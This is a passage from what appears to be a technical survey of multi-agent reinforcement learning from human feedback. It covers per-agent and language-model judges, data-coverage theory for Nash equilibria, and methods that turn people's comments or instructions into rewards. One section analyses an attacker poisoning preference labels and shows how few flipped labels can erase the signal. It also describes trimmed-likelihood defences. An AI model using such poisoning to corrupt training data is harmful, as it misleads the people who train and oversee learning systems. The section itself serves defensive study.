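Agent-level labels helped most where the criterion involved several boats. But Kim and colleagues did not fine-tune any boats with the team-level model, so the experiment doesn't show that agent-level labels led to better behaviour than team-level ones. Fine-tuning also improved behaviour only modestly. Using a reward model that predicted the script's judgements about crossing paths with 99.3% accuracy made the boats only about 6 percentage points more compliant.

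One reason may be that the boats still had their original task. Kim and colleagues added the learned reward to the original reward, and the defenders' success rate stayed between 85% and 90%. When they weighted the learned reward much more heavily, the success rate fell to zero. Randomly flipping 10% of the labels had a smaller effect, lowering the model's accuracy on crossing paths to 95.0%.

### One judge per agent

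When agents have different jobs, each can have its own judge. In the MAGPIE method of Mu and colleagues, each agent's judge compares two clips of the team and picks the one in which that agent contributed more. A Bradley–Terry model for each agent turns these choices into a local reward $\hat r^i(s,\mathbf{a})$. The team then trains on the sum of the local rewards with QMIX, a value-decomposition algorithm.

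Adding up the rewards discards the judges' assessments of who contributed what, so QMIX has to divide the credit again. Separate judges can still make the team total more accurate, because each one answers an easier question.

Mu and colleagues prove that a joint policy that maximizes this sum is a Nash equilibrium under the true team reward, although an equilibrium may still be a poor outcome. The proof requires seven assumptions, several of them routine, such as that a judge's preferences don't contradict one another. The assumptions allow any monotonic combination of the local rewards, meaning one in which the team's reward rises whenever one agent's does, and a sum is the simplest such combination.

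The most demanding assumption is that a judge prefers an agent's new behaviour exactly when it raises the team's expected return. To do this, the judge would have to ignore luck in the clips and know how one agent's actions affect the rest of the team. The judge would then have to solve most of the credit-assignment problem unaided, although the method relies on the judge to solve it for the learner.

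Another assumption is that an agent's gain always outweighs the harm it does to others. Suppose a cook takes over the only pot, which raises its own contribution by 3 but lowers its partner's by 4. The cook's judge approves, even though the team is worse off. Mu and colleagues add a penalty to the reward model's training when the clip preferred for an agent has a lower estimated team total. Removing the penalty made little difference in their tests, which replaced judges with rules that already took teamwork into account.

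Summing the local rewards also requires all the judges to use the same scale. According to the proof, comparisons determine each local reward only up to a positive scale factor and an added constant, and the result for a limited number of labels assumes that the scale factor is the same for every agent. Collecting labels separately for each agent doesn't guarantee this. If one agent's reward model were ten times as large as another's, the team would learn mostly to please the first agent's judge.

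Hand-written rules provided all the labels in the experiments. The tasks were three small coordination games and a simulated phone factory in which each of three stations set its own working speed. In all four, MAGPIE came close to the scores of QMIX trained on the true reward. In a game where three agents spread out over three landmarks, it learned slightly more slowly than QMIX and finished with a slightly lower score. These are good results for the algorithm, but the rules measured much the same things as the true reward, such as distance to the landmarks, collisions, finished phones and energy use. Their labels therefore matched the true reward more closely than people's judgements would.

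MAGPIE also beat two methods that use team-level labels, but Mu and colleagues gave those methods a random team label whenever the agents' individual labels conflicted, to imitate an overwhelmed judge. The experiment therefore cannot show that team-level judging breaks down, because that assumption is built into the labels. A fairer comparison would have people judge the same clips both agent by agent and as a team.

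### Language models as judges

Lin, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Speaking the Language of Teamwork*, also judge agents one at a time, but with a language model. They point out that if one agent helps and another gets in the way during the same step, there may be no good answer about the team as a whole. Their prompt therefore describes the situation from one agent's point of view, and the model decides whether that agent's action helped the team. These answers train a function $\sigma^i$ that scores situations for agent $i$, where $o^i$ and $o'^i$ are the agent's views before and after the action. Its reward is the change in score:

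$$r^i = \sigma^i(o'^i) - \sigma^i(o^i)$$

Language models sometimes give different answers to the same question, so Lin and colleagues ask more than once. Inconsistent answers then produce a weak reward instead of a strong but misleading one. If the model picks the new situation in two answers out of four, the best fit under the Bradley–Terry model gives both situations the same score, and the reward is zero. If it picks the new situation in three answers out of four, the best fit scores the new situation about 1.1 higher.

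Repeating a question helps a lot when errors are random. If each answer is wrong 30% of the time, the majority of four independent answers is wrong only about 8% of the time. Another 26% of cases are ties, which give no reward. But asking again can't correct a mistake that the model makes every time.

Lin and colleagues tested this by taking labels from a hand-written rule and randomly flipping some of them. In one game, two agents have to press two switches to open a door. With labels that were 80% accurate, the team reached the best possible return when training used four answers per question. At 70% accuracy, training on one answer per question failed, while training on four produced some useful policies. The flips were random, and repeating a question removes that kind of error.

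With real language models, the results depended on the model and the game. Agents trained on GPT-4o's labels solved the switch game, but those trained on labels from the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, did not. With a compressed version of Llama 3.1 70B, agents learned slowly when the model gave one answer per question but reached the best return when it gave two. In another game, where five pistons push a ball, GPT-4o had some trouble with the physics and the agents learned more slowly. These models date from 2024, and newer ones would probably make fewer mistakes.

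The hand-written rule was also imperfect. In a rescue game, it always required one agent to clear the rubble blocking a path first, even when the agent was standing next to other rubble. Agents trained on GPT-4o's labels learned slightly faster than those trained on the rule's labels.

The switch-game prompt instructs the model to assume that the teammate will take the best action for the team. This keeps two agents from hesitating over which switch to take and from doing a lazy partner's work. But it could cause problems when the teammate is a person, who will not always take the best action, because an agent trained on these labels has little incentive to adapt. Carroll and colleagues found the same weakness in self-play agents, which acted as if their partners would play perfectly.

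### Judges who see only the neighbours

In a large network, such as the traffic lights of a city, no judge could watch every agent. Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Networked Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, have judges compare clips of one agent and its neighbours up to $\kappa$ links away. They use no reward model. Instead, the agents try small random changes and keep what the judges like:

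1. Each agent $i$ draws a random change $v_i$ to the parameters of its policy.
2. The team plays with its current policies, then with the changed ones, where $\mu$ sets the size of the change.
3. For each agent, several judges compare the two clips of its neighbourhood. The share that prefers the changed policies is $\hat p_i$.
4. Each agent moves its parameters in the direction of its own change if the judges liked the result, and in the opposite direction if they didn't.

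Under the Bradley–Terry model, each agent's estimate of the direction to move in, averaged over $K$ pairs of clips, is

$$\hat g_i = \frac{1}{K\mu}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log\frac{\hat p_i^k}{1-\hat p_i^k}\; v_i$$

The logarithm is about 1 if 73% of judges prefer the changed policies and about −1 if 27% do. Dai and colleagues call the method "zeroth-order" because it estimates the direction of improvement only by comparing outcomes.

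All the agents change their policies at once, so judges may prefer a clip because of what another agent did. An agent therefore sometimes gets credit for a useless or harmful change. These errors average out over many updates because the agents draw their changes independently. The method can thus assign credit without asking judges which agent deserves it, but it needs an enormous number of comparisons.

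Dai and colleagues prove that the method approaches a point where small changes to the policies no longer help. The error from seeing only part of the network shrinks as clips get longer and neighbourhoods larger. The guarantee is loose for their experiments, however, because each judge saw only direct neighbours.

The team came close to the best possible result with four agents on a small grid. With 20 agents hunting prey, it outperformed both a centralised method that learns from preferences and a method that learns from the true reward. Larger neighbourhoods also improved the hunting results. Dai and colleagues report no human judges in either test and suggest that a trained preference model could supply the answers.

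### What the judge has to do

These methods give the judge very different jobs:

| Source | Question for the judge | What provided the labels | Amount of judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bui and colleagues | Which team clip is better? | Quality of the recordings, or GPT-4o | 1,000–2,000 pairs per task |
| Kim and colleagues | Which agents did well and which did poorly? | A script written by ChatGPT | 10,000 episodes per criterion |
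| Mu and colleagues | In which clip did this agent contribute more? | Hand-written rules | 300 pairs per agent in each round of feedback |
| Lin and colleagues | Did this agent's action help the team? | Language models, or a hand-written rule | 1,000–4,400 pairs per task, sometimes with repeated answers |
| Dai and colleagues | Which clip of this neighbourhood is better? | No human judges reported | 20,000–500,000 answers per agent for each update |

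Christiano and colleagues' contractors took three to five seconds per comparison. At that pace, a person could label 2,000 pairs for Bui and colleagues in under three hours, although a battle with 20 units on each side would surely take longer to judge than one simulated robot. One round of feedback for a three-agent team in MAGPIE would take 45 to 75 minutes in total at the same pace. Marking 10,000 boat episodes at 30 seconds each would take about 83 hours. Dai and colleagues use two million answers for a single update of their four-agent grid team. At three seconds per answer, that would take more than two months of non-stop work.

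Team-level labels are the cheapest to collect, but the judge has to weigh everyone's behaviour at once. Judging one agent is a narrower question, but it requires the judge to know that agent's job and how the agent affects the others. None of these experiments measured how accurately people answer either kind of question, so it isn't clear that the narrower one is easier.

The judge may also be a member of the team. *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Teaming* (Bhambri, Murthy and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a person who controls a robot arm holding a peg, while an AI agent controls another arm holding a plate with a hole in it. The person has already decided where to bring the peg and wants the plate held flat there. The agent doesn't know this plan, so it shows the person two clips of both arms moving and asks which is better.

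To make those clips, the agent has to predict what the person would do. If it predicts the wrong place for the peg, the person may reject the clip even though the plate moved well. The agent can't tell whether the peg or the plate was the problem. Team-level labels have the same ambiguity, but here the judge is also one of the two contributors.

Bhambri and colleagues call a person flexible if several team strategies would suit them. In their setup, this flexibility makes the agent's task harder, because the partner follows a randomly chosen strategy in each training episode and the agent must be ready for all of them. They adapted three single-agent methods of preference learning to driving and robot-movement tasks, using precomputed policies in place of people. The methods worked well only when the partner had a single strategy and the agent had full access to the partner's policy. In that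 case, the partner is a predictable part of the environment, so the problem becomes one of training a single agent.

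## What must the feedback data cover?

A judge can only compare behaviour that appears in the clips, so when a team learns from a fixed set of labels, somebody has to decide in advance what the clips will show. Recordings of good teamwork are not enough on their own, even if there are millions of them and every label is honest. To tell whether a joint policy is a Nash equilibrium, a learner needs to know what an agent would have gained or lost by doing something else, and these recordings don't show that.

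### Two games with the same data

Zhang and colleagues prove this with a pair of very small games. One player chooses the row, $a_1$ or $a_2$, and the other chooses the column, $b_1$ or $b_2$. The games are zero-sum, so the column player loses whatever the row player wins. These are the row player's payoffs:

| Joint action | Game 1 | Game 2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| $(a_1, b_1)$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $(a_1, b_2)$ | 1 | 0 |
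| $(a_2, b_1)$ | 0 | 1 |
| $(a_2, b_2)$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In game 1, $a_1$ earns the row player 0.5 more than $a_2$ whatever the column player does, and $b_1$ is likewise better for the column player, so the equilibrium is $(a_1, b_1)$. In game 2, the preferences are reversed and the equilibrium is $(a_2, b_2)$.

Suppose the dataset contains only $(a_1, b_1)$ and $(a_2, b_2)$. The data then include perfect play whichever game is real. But in each game the two joint actions have equal payoffs, so the Bradley–Terry model predicts that judges will split evenly between them. No number of these labels can be enough to determine which game the players are in.

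Let $p$ be the probability that the learned row player chooses $a_1$, and $q$ the probability that the learned column player chooses $b_1$. In game 1 the row player could gain $0.5(1-p)$ by switching to $a_1$, and the column player could gain $0.5(1-q)$ by switching to $b_1$. Working out game 2 in the same way gives

$$\text{Nash-gap}_1 = 1 - \frac{p+q}{2}, \qquad \text{Nash-gap}_2 = \frac{p+q}{2}$$

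The two gaps always add up to 1, so at least one of them is 0.5 or more. A learner that plays perfectly in one game has the largest possible gap in the other.

Labels on a single player's deviation can distinguish the two games. An example is a comparison of $(a_1, b_1)$ with $(a_2, b_1)$, where only the row player's action differs. A judge speaking for the row player prefers the first with a probability of 62% in game 1 and 38% in game 2. With about 45 such labels, the majority would indicate the right game about 95% of the time. If the judge never made mistakes, one label would be enough. A single deviation is sufficient only because the game is known to be one of these two. If the payoffs could be anything, the learner would also need data on what the column player gains by changing actions.

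### Three levels of coverage

Zhang and colleagues distinguish three levels of coverage:

- Single-policy coverage means that the data include what happens when everyone follows a particular equilibrium.
- Unilateral coverage means that they also include what happens when any one agent switches to any other policy while the rest keep to the equilibrium.
- Uniform coverage means that they include what happens under every joint policy.

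In a one-step game with five agents and six actions each, covering one equilibrium in which each agent plays a fixed action requires data on only one joint action. Unilateral coverage requires 26, and uniform coverage requires all 7,776.

Their first theorem is the negative result above: with single-policy coverage alone, no algorithm can guarantee an approximate Nash equilibrium. According to the second, unilateral coverage is enough to find one, given enough comparisons. The proof assumes a linear Markov game, in which the reward of agent $i$ at step $h$ is a weighted sum of known features:

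$$r_{i,h}(s,\mathbf{a}) = \phi(s,\mathbf{a})^\top \theta_{i,h}$$

Here $\phi$ is a list of $d$ numbers describing the state and the joint action, such as how many onions are in the pot, and $\theta_{i,h}$ holds the unknown weights. The probabilities of the next state must be linear in the same features. The theorems assume that features meeting these conditions are given in advance. Most experiments use neural networks that learn their own features, so the theorems don't apply to them.

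Features also change what it means to cover something. Nika, Mandal and colleagues, in *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, measure the coverage of rewards with a matrix built from the differences between paired clips $\tau$ and $\tau'$:

$$\Sigma^- = \mathbb{E}\left[\big(\phi(\tau)-\phi(\tau')\big)\big(\phi(\tau)-\phi(\tau')\big)^\top\right]$$

If both clips in every pair contain the same number of collisions, the labels can't show how much collisions matter, even if the dataset contains many of them. The data must also show how the environment responds to the agents' actions.

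The negative result matters less for a team whose members share one reward. Developers can train such a team as a single agent, and Nika and colleagues note that the data for a single agent need only cover one good policy. If that policy is the best the team can do, no member could gain by deviating from it.

Even unilateral coverage doesn't ensure that a team learns the best equilibrium. In the corridor where both cooks earn 10 by going clockwise and 4 by going anticlockwise, suppose the data cover the anticlockwise convention and every deviation from it by one cook. In each of those deviations, the cooks meet head-on and earn nothing. The learner correctly concludes that neither cook should change direction alone, but it never learns that going clockwise earns 10, because the data include no case where both cooks change at once.

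### What happens after a deviation

In a longer game, a deviation can also lead to states that good play never reaches. *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (2025) gives an example in which agents learn by copying an expert pair. Agent 2 moves first and chooses between a state where nothing happens and a state where the two play a further game. Agent 1 would win that game if it played well, so the expert agent 2 always avoids it, and the recordings contain no examples from which the copy of agent 1 could learn to play it. A new opponent can choose the further game and beat the copy, though that choice would be a mistake against the expert.

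*Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) shows that even zero imitation error, as researchers commonly measure it, does not in general guarantee a Nash equilibrium. The guarantee improves if the expert has a dominant strategy, meaning that its best action is the same whatever the others do, but this is rarely true in teamwork.

Freihaut, Viano and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Equilibria from Data*, prove that the amount of expert data an agent needs depends on a coefficient that measures how much more often a deviation leads to a state than the recorded play does. The coefficient is infinite if a deviation leads to a state that the recorded play never reaches. Viano, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation*, show that in linear games, well-chosen features can reduce this problem by letting an agent apply what it learned in one state to a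 similar one. In the extreme case they give, where every state has identical features, the coefficient takes its lowest possible value, but the features are almost always too crude to describe the game.

Gessler and colleagues attributed the failures of self-play agents in Overcooked to the same kind of gap, although those agents had learned from their own experience instead of copying anyone.

### Learning from the labels in practice

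Zhang and colleagues also give a practical method for neural networks, which makes two additions to the usual training on a learned reward.

The first smooths the reward over time. Bradley–Terry labels depend only on a clip's total reward, so a reward model could assign a three-step clip rewards of 6, 0 and 0 or of 2, 2 and 2 and fit the labels equally well. The even split gives the agents more guidance, so Zhang and colleagues penalise the squared difference between the rewards at neighbouring steps, which comes to 36 for the uneven split and zero for the even one.

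Smoothing helped in two games from a standard set in which agents are particles moving on a plane. In Spread, agents have to cover several landmarks. In Reference, each agent knows only where its partner should go and has to tell its partner. Smoothing didn't help in Tag, a chasing game, or in Overcooked. This is probably because the reward in Spread and Reference depends on distances, which change gradually. In Tag and Overcooked, a catch or a soup delivery produces its reward all at once, and smoothing spreads that reward over steps that didn't earn it.

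The second addition is a penalty that lowers the reward for behaviour that is rare in the data, where the agents could otherwise exploit the reward model's errors. Zhang and colleagues report that the penalty made training more stable and effective. However, it also keeps the agents close to the recorded behaviour, so if the data show only smooth teamwork, it discourages an agent from trying an unusual response to an unusual partner.

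To test the effect of coverage, they compared datasets ranging from expert play alone to mixtures that added weaker play and deviations by single agents. They conclude that the results support the theory. However, all the labels were simulated, and the test games (Spread, Reference and Overcooked) are cooperative, so the theorem doesn't rule out learning from good play in them. Varied data could help in these games for a simpler reason. Two clips of expert play are about equally good, so the label is nearly random, while a comparison between an expert and a beginner gives the reward model much more information.

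### Corrupted labels

So far the labels have been noisy but not deliberately falsified. Nika and colleagues assume that an attacker inspects the whole dataset and alters up to a fraction $\epsilon$ of it in any way, including the clips themselves.

The two small games show why label tampering is dangerous when the data includes few comparisons of a deviation. In game 1, 62% of honest labels favour $(a_1, b_1)$ over the row player's deviation. An attacker who flips just over 12 of every 100 labels on that comparison produces an even split, which makes the two games look identical again. If a tenth of the dataset concerns the deviation, the attacker needs to alter only about 1.2% of all labels.

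Nika and colleagues estimate the reward weights using trimmed maximum likelihood. The algorithm fits the Bradley–Terry model, sets aside the comparisons that are least probable under the fit, and refits the model to the rest. How much it sets aside depends on $\epsilon$, so the designer has to guess how much of the data is corrupt. The algorithm also can't distinguish an attacker from an honest person with unusual tastes.

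The algorithm then uses the estimate to calculate, for each joint policy, an optimistic value for what each agent could earn by deviating and a pessimistic value for what it earns by staying. The difference, summed over the agents, is very likely to be at least as large as the true Nash gap. The algorithm outputs the joint policy with the smallest sum.

For $n$ agents and $m$ comparisons, with most other factors left out, the true gap is at most of the order of

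$$n\,\epsilon^{1-o(1)} + \frac{n}{\sqrt m} \quad \text{(uniform coverage)}, \qquad n\sqrt{\epsilon} + \frac{n}{\sqrt m} \quad \text{(unilateral coverage)}$$

More data shrinks only the second term in each bound. Because of the $o(1)$, the first bound is not quite proportional to $\epsilon$. Cutting corruption from 1% to 0.25% reduces $\epsilon$ by three quarters but only halves $\sqrt\epsilon$, from 0.1 to 0.05.

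The square root appears because thinner coverage gives a weaker kind of guarantee. With uniform coverage, the error in the estimated weights is roughly proportional to $\epsilon$. Without it, the estimator controls only the average squared error on data like its training data, and if that squared error is proportional to $\epsilon$, the error is proportional to $\sqrt\epsilon$. Several sets of weights may then fit the labels about equally well, so the algorithm searches among them for the set that makes the gap largest and guards against that one. Nika and colleagues leave open whether another method could improve on the square root.

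The bound for uniform coverage is weaker than it looks, because its full form multiplies $\epsilon$ by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps in the game. For ten steps this factor is already above 22,000, which makes the guarantee useless at 1% corruption, and an Overcooked round has 400 steps. Nika and colleagues ran no experiments, so their work doesn't show how well the algorithms perform with corrupted labels in practice.

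### Settling for a coarse correlated equilibrium

Both algorithms have to check every joint policy, which is impractical for all but the smallest games. There is also no known efficient way to find a Nash equilibrium in general. Nika and colleagues therefore offer a third algorithm that targets a coarse correlated equilibrium, which is easier to find.

In a coarse correlated equilibrium, the agents may coordinate through a shared random signal. Each agent must decide whether to follow the plan before learning the signal, and none can raise its expected return by opting out. Suppose the two cooks in the corridor both go clockwise if a shared coin lands heads and anticlockwise if it lands tails, earning 7 on average. A cook who ignored the coin and always went clockwise would earn 10 half the time and nothing otherwise, an average of 5, so neither gains by opting out.

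The new algorithm works backwards from the last step and treats each step as a small game. The agents play each game repeatedly in simulation, shifting towards actions that would have done well against the others. Their average play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, and the error from corruption remains of order $\sqrt\epsilon$. The algorithm runs in quasi-polynomial time, which is slower than polynomial time but far faster than checking every policy.

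However, the agents need the shared signal when they act. If each cook tossed a separate coin, they would collide half the time and average 3.5. This requirement is a serious problem when one cook is a person who doesn't know about the coin.

Aiming for the easier target, coarse correlated equilibrium, doesn't reduce the need for coverage either. In the pair of games above, its gaps also add up to 1, because each player's gain from deviating doesn't depend on what the other does.

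*Learning in Continuous Games from Pairwise Preference Feedback* (Barakat, 2026) identifies another difficulty: comparisons that record only which action is better don't, in general, determine the coarse correlated equilibria, which depend on how strong the preferences are. They do determine which joint actions are Nash equilibria. For example, suppose a plan puts an agent in one of two situations with equal probability. Ignoring the plan would gain the agent 1 in the first and lose it 3 in the second, so on average it should follow the plan. If the gain were 4 instead of 1, it should ignore the plan. A judge who always picks the better action in each situation would give the same answers whether the gain was 1 or 4.

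Nika and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming the Bradley–Terry model, under which the strength of a preference can be inferred from how often judges pick the worse clip. The fallback therefore relies on the strong assumption that people make mistakes in the way the formula predicts.

### Collecting the missing comparisons

A fixed dataset has to cover deviations from an equilibrium that is still unknown when the data is collected. If people can answer questions during training, the questions can be about deviations from the agents' current policies.

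Mu and colleagues describe an idealised procedure of this kind. It takes the current joint policy, changes one agent's policy, and shows that agent's judge a clip of each version. If the judge prefers the change, the agent keeps it. The procedure ends when no judge prefers any change by a single agent. If the judges are right, the result is a Nash equilibrium. Every comparison labels a unilateral deviation, so none is wasted on changes by several agents at once. However, the number of possible changes grows quickly with the number of steps. In Amato's three-step example, where each agent has 128 policies, the final check for two agents takes 254 comparisons. With five steps, it takes more than four billion.

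The practical version of their method asks the judges about recent play at regular intervals, but the clips may not contain the deviations that matter. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) gives a counterexample for a related method, which trains language models on repeated rounds of preferences. In that example, collecting new feedback in every round isn't enough for efficient exploration, so a learner also needs an incentive to try actions it rarely takes.

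One option is to choose deliberately which clips to compare. In *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025) gather clips in batches and use experimental design to pick the most informative pairs. For single agents, their method needed few comparisons to compete with training on the true reward. For a team, the selection would also have to favour pairs that show what one agent gains by deviating.

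Another option is to let the learner ask an expert what to do in states it reaches during its own play, as Freihaut and colleagues do. The learner then no longer depends on which states the recordings cover. One of their algorithms needs on the order of $\varepsilon^{-4}$ queries to reach a Nash gap of $\varepsilon$, so halving the gap takes 16 times as many. It relies on a separate routine that computes the best response to any policy. The other algorithm doesn't need that routine, but halving the gap takes 256 times as many queries.

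For linear games, Viano and colleagues reduce this to a number that depends on the features rather than the number of states. A neural-network version clearly outperformed plain copying in tic-tac-toe and Connect Four. The expert here is a policy that already plays an equilibrium and can answer in any position. People can't always do that, particularly in the odd positions a half-trained agent gets into.

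Comparisons take less effort from people, and Barakat shows that they can be enough in some games. In his method, each player compares two of its own actions in every round while the others' actions stay fixed, then moves slightly in the preferred direction. He proves that, even if the comparisons are wrong at a constant rate, play converges to the set of Nash equilibria in ordinal potential games, where a single function ranks each player's options in the same order as the player does. Games with a shared team reward qualify because the reward is such a function. But his games have a single step and continuous actions, so the proof doesn't cover a kitchen where each action affects later choices.

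Whether the judge remembers earlier rounds also matters. *Online Learning and Equilibrium Computation with Ranking Feedback* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies learners that see only a ranking of their options. It measures regret, which is how much more a learner would have earned by taking the single best action in every round. If every player's average regret shrinks to zero, the players' average play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium.

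Liu and colleagues prove that this can be impossible when each ranking reflects only the current round. An action that is slightly better in most rounds but disastrous in a few may rank first most of the time. It becomes possible if the payoffs change slowly enough, or if the judge ranks all the options by their average results so far and the rankings are not too deterministic. The second condition is easier for a long-term user to meet than for a series of contractors who each label a few clips.

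## How can people correct a team while it is learning or working?

People can often say in a sentence what a team should change, for example after watching three cooking agents crowd around the same tomato, but a learning algorithm needs a number. People can also agree on a convention with the agents before training, or briefly take control themselves. These methods differ in how much work they take and in whether the person's input or the existing reward takes priority when they conflict.

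### Turning a comment into a reward

M³HF, the method of Wang and colleagues, gives agents an extra reward for following a person's comment. In the main tests, three cooks make salads in a small kitchen, and each sees only the five-by-five area around it. The method repeats this cycle up to five times:

1. The cooks train for 5,000 episodes.
2. Training pauses, and a person comments on a video of the cooks playing with their policies fixed.
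3. The language model GPT-4o sorts the comment into instructions for particular cooks and instructions for everyone.
4. For each cook, GPT-4o picks a reward template and fills in the details. There are templates for the distance between two things, for taking a certain action and for getting an object into a certain state, among others.
5. The new reward joins the cook's existing ones, and training resumes.

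If the person wants the red chef to fetch the onion, GPT-4o chooses the distance template, and that chef's new reward at each step is

$$R_{\text{onion}} = -\lVert x_{\text{chef}} - x_{\text{onion}} \rVert$$

where $x$ stands for a position. A chef three columns and four rows away from the onion gets −5. After moving one row closer, it gets about −4.2. The original reward pays 10 points for chopping a vegetable and 200 for delivering the right salad, whereas the distance reward changes with almost every move. But it captures only part of the comment, because it pays nothing for chopping the onion and gives the other two chefs no reason to leave it alone.

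Each chef trains on a weighted sum of its rewards. When reward number $M$ joins the pool, it starts with a weight of $1/M$, and the older rewards shrink by a factor that depends on their age:

$$w_m \leftarrow w_m\,\alpha^{M-m} \quad \text{for } m < M$$

Here $\alpha$ is a constant between 0 and 1. The algorithm then divides all the weights by their sum. After the next block of training, it scores the team on the original reward alone and moves the newest weight by a small amount $\beta$:

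$$w_M \leftarrow \begin{cases} w_M + \beta & \text{if the original score rose} \\ \max(0,\; w_M - \beta) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

For example, if $\alpha = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the onion reward enters with a weight of 0.5, while the original reward's weight shrinks from 1 to 0.9. Dividing each weight by their sum gives 0.36 for the onion reward and 0.64 for the original. If the team then does better on the original reward, the onion reward's weight rises to 0.46; otherwise it falls to 0.26.

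The original reward is the oldest in the pool, so its weight shrinks fastest. With the same $\alpha$ and no adjustments for performance, that weight falls to 0.14 after five comments, even though the original reward is still the only way to test whether a comment was useful.

### Five comments in a salad kitchen

Wang and colleagues tested M³HF on two recipes in each of three kitchens. In all six combinations, it beat three methods that learn without human feedback, including IPPO, the algorithm M³HF uses to train each cook. The most detailed results come from a divided kitchen, where the cooks must work across a partition to make a salad of lettuce, onion and tomato. The figures are means and standard deviations over three training runs per method.

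| Version | Average return |
|---|---:|
| IPPO, no comments | 27.4 ± 4.9 |
| Comments only once, at the start of training | 43.1 ± 10.3 |
| Comments turned into rewards without parsing | 45.3 ± 5.2 |
| Parsed comments, no adjustment for performance | 68.7 ± 4.1 |
| Full M³HF | 102.7 ± 10.8 |

Adjusting the weights and parsing both helped considerably. The advantage of repeated comments is harder to interpret, because the single round of comments came at the start of training, when the cooks had learned too little for comments to be useful. A single round halfway through training would have been a fairer comparison.

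For the same kitchen and recipe, Wang and colleagues also report a return of 164.8 ± 1.2 after only 400 of the 1,000 training iterations, and they don't explain why it differs from 102.7. The lower figure may be an average over all of training, including the early part when the cooks earned little, but that is a guess. The higher figure appears in a comparison with bonuses that the researchers wrote by hand. The best of these rewarded a cook for picking up or chopping any ingredient, and it reached 94.9 ± 10.7 by the end of training. Several rounds of human comments did far better than this simple bonus if M³HF's true figure is 164.8, but only a little better if it is 102.7.

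M³HF also outperformed the methods it was compared with on most measures, including the share of matches won, in a simulated five-a-side football game. The person usually watched the first minute of play and gave advice such as "agents should run into space". Wang and colleagues don't report how many people gave comments in either game.

### When the advice is bad

Wang and colleagues tested the effect of poor feedback by simulating it. In their example, the chefs had coordinated badly, but the comment said they had made two salads and there was "Nothing to improve". A team trained on feedback like this finished slightly below plain IPPO, so it lost the benefit of human help but little more. But false praise is a mild form of bad advice, since it doesn't call for any change in behavior. An instruction that sent all three chefs after the onion would be a much harder test of the weighting rule.

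Wang and colleagues also offer a proof that the team keeps its gains from helpful comments and loses at most a fixed amount to unhelpful ones, as measured by the original reward. This guarantee is weak. The proof assumes that the cooks learn a nearly optimal policy for their current reward, but IPPO earned 27 points in a game where a good team earns more than 200. It also assumes that a bad comment soon loses its influence, but the rule subtracts $\beta$ from the comment's weight just once, and after the next comment arrives, only the gradual decay reduces it further.

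The "fixed amount" can be very large too. The proof limits the loss to $2/(1-\gamma)$ times the largest change in the combined reward, and with the experiments' discount factor of 0.99 this multiplier is 200. If the original reward's weight falls by 0.1, the reward for a delivery falls by 20 points. The guarantee then allows a loss of 4,000 points, although a perfect episode earns less than 230. It is therefore of little use here, as is the bound of Nika and colleagues for corrupted preference datasets in a long game.

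A vision-language model, which takes in images as well as text, could in principle replace the person, but Gemini 1.5 Pro's feedback brought little benefit when Wang and colleagues showed it the same videos at one frame per second. The human commenter noticed that the cooks had the wrong vegetables and weren't cutting and mixing them before serving, while the model made suggestions like "improve coordination", which are hard to turn into a reward. Gemini 1.5 Pro dates from 2024, so we can't infer much from this about what current models could do. Researchers are still working on this kind of guidance, for example in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), and repeating the salad test with a newer model would take few resources.

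Better commenters, human or not, would not fix a more basic problem with M³HF. Suppose the person wants the red chef to keep out of a narrow passage while someone else is working there, even if the salad takes longer. The chef obeys, the team delivers fewer salads, and the algorithm lowers the comment's weight because the original score has dropped. If the person repeats the comment, it gets a fresh weight, but the algorithm will lower that too. M³HF can speed up learning when the original reward is right but hard to learn from, though it is poorly suited to correcting a reward that leaves out something people care about.

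### Agreeing on a convention in words

The conflict disappears when several solutions earn the same score, because a person can then choose one without lowering the team's score. *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination* (Hu and Sadigh, 2023) uses a written instruction to make that choice.

One example is a game called Say-Select. Five balls lie on a table, some worth 1 point and the rest worth −1. Alice can see the values but can't touch the balls. Bob is blindfolded. On each turn, Alice says a number from 1 to 5, and Bob either picks up a ball or ends the game. Any ball he picks up goes back on the table with a value of −1.

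The natural solution is for Bob to take the ball Alice names and stop when she repeats a number. But an arbitrary code in which "two" means ball 5 would work just as well, and separate training runs settle on different codes, as in the lever game.

Hu and Sadigh give Bob the instruction "I should select the same number as my partner". A small language model reads it together with Alice's latest number and assigns a probability $p_{\text{LM}}$ to each of Bob's actions. Bob then chooses the action that maximizes

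$$Q(h,a) + \lambda \log p_{\text{LM}}(a \mid h, \text{instruction})$$

where $Q$ is the action value he has learned from the game's reward, $h$ is what he has heard, and $\lambda$ sets the influence of the instruction.

Suppose Alice says "three" and Bob has learned that two codes are equally good, so picking ball 3 and picking ball 5 each have a value of 1. If the language model gives ball 3 a probability of 0.8 and ball 5 a probability of 0.05, then with $\lambda = 0.25$ the totals are about 0.94 and 0.25, and Bob picks ball 3. Now Alice says "three" again, but picking ball 3 would lose a point, while stopping is worth zero. If the language model still gives ball 3 a probability of 0.8 and gives stopping 0.05, the totals are about −1.06 for ball 3 and −0.75 for stopping, so Bob stops even though the instruction doesn't mention stopping.

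If $\lambda$ were 0.5, the totals would be −1.11 and −1.50, and Bob would obey the instruction and lose a point. With $\lambda$ at 0.25, the value Hu and Sadigh used, all ten training runs ended in the natural solution.

In Hanabi, they trained one agent to treat colour hints as a signal to play a card and another to treat number hints that way. Both scored almost as well in self-play as an agent trained without instructions. Ten people then played one game with each of three partners:

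| Partner | Average score (standard error) | Games lost |
|---|---:|---:|
| Agent trained without an instruction | 9.80 (3.35) | 5 of 10 |
| Instructed agent, instruction hidden from the person | 7.80 (3.23) | 6 of 10 |
| Instructed agent, instruction shown to the person | 18.70 (2.18) | 1 of 10 |

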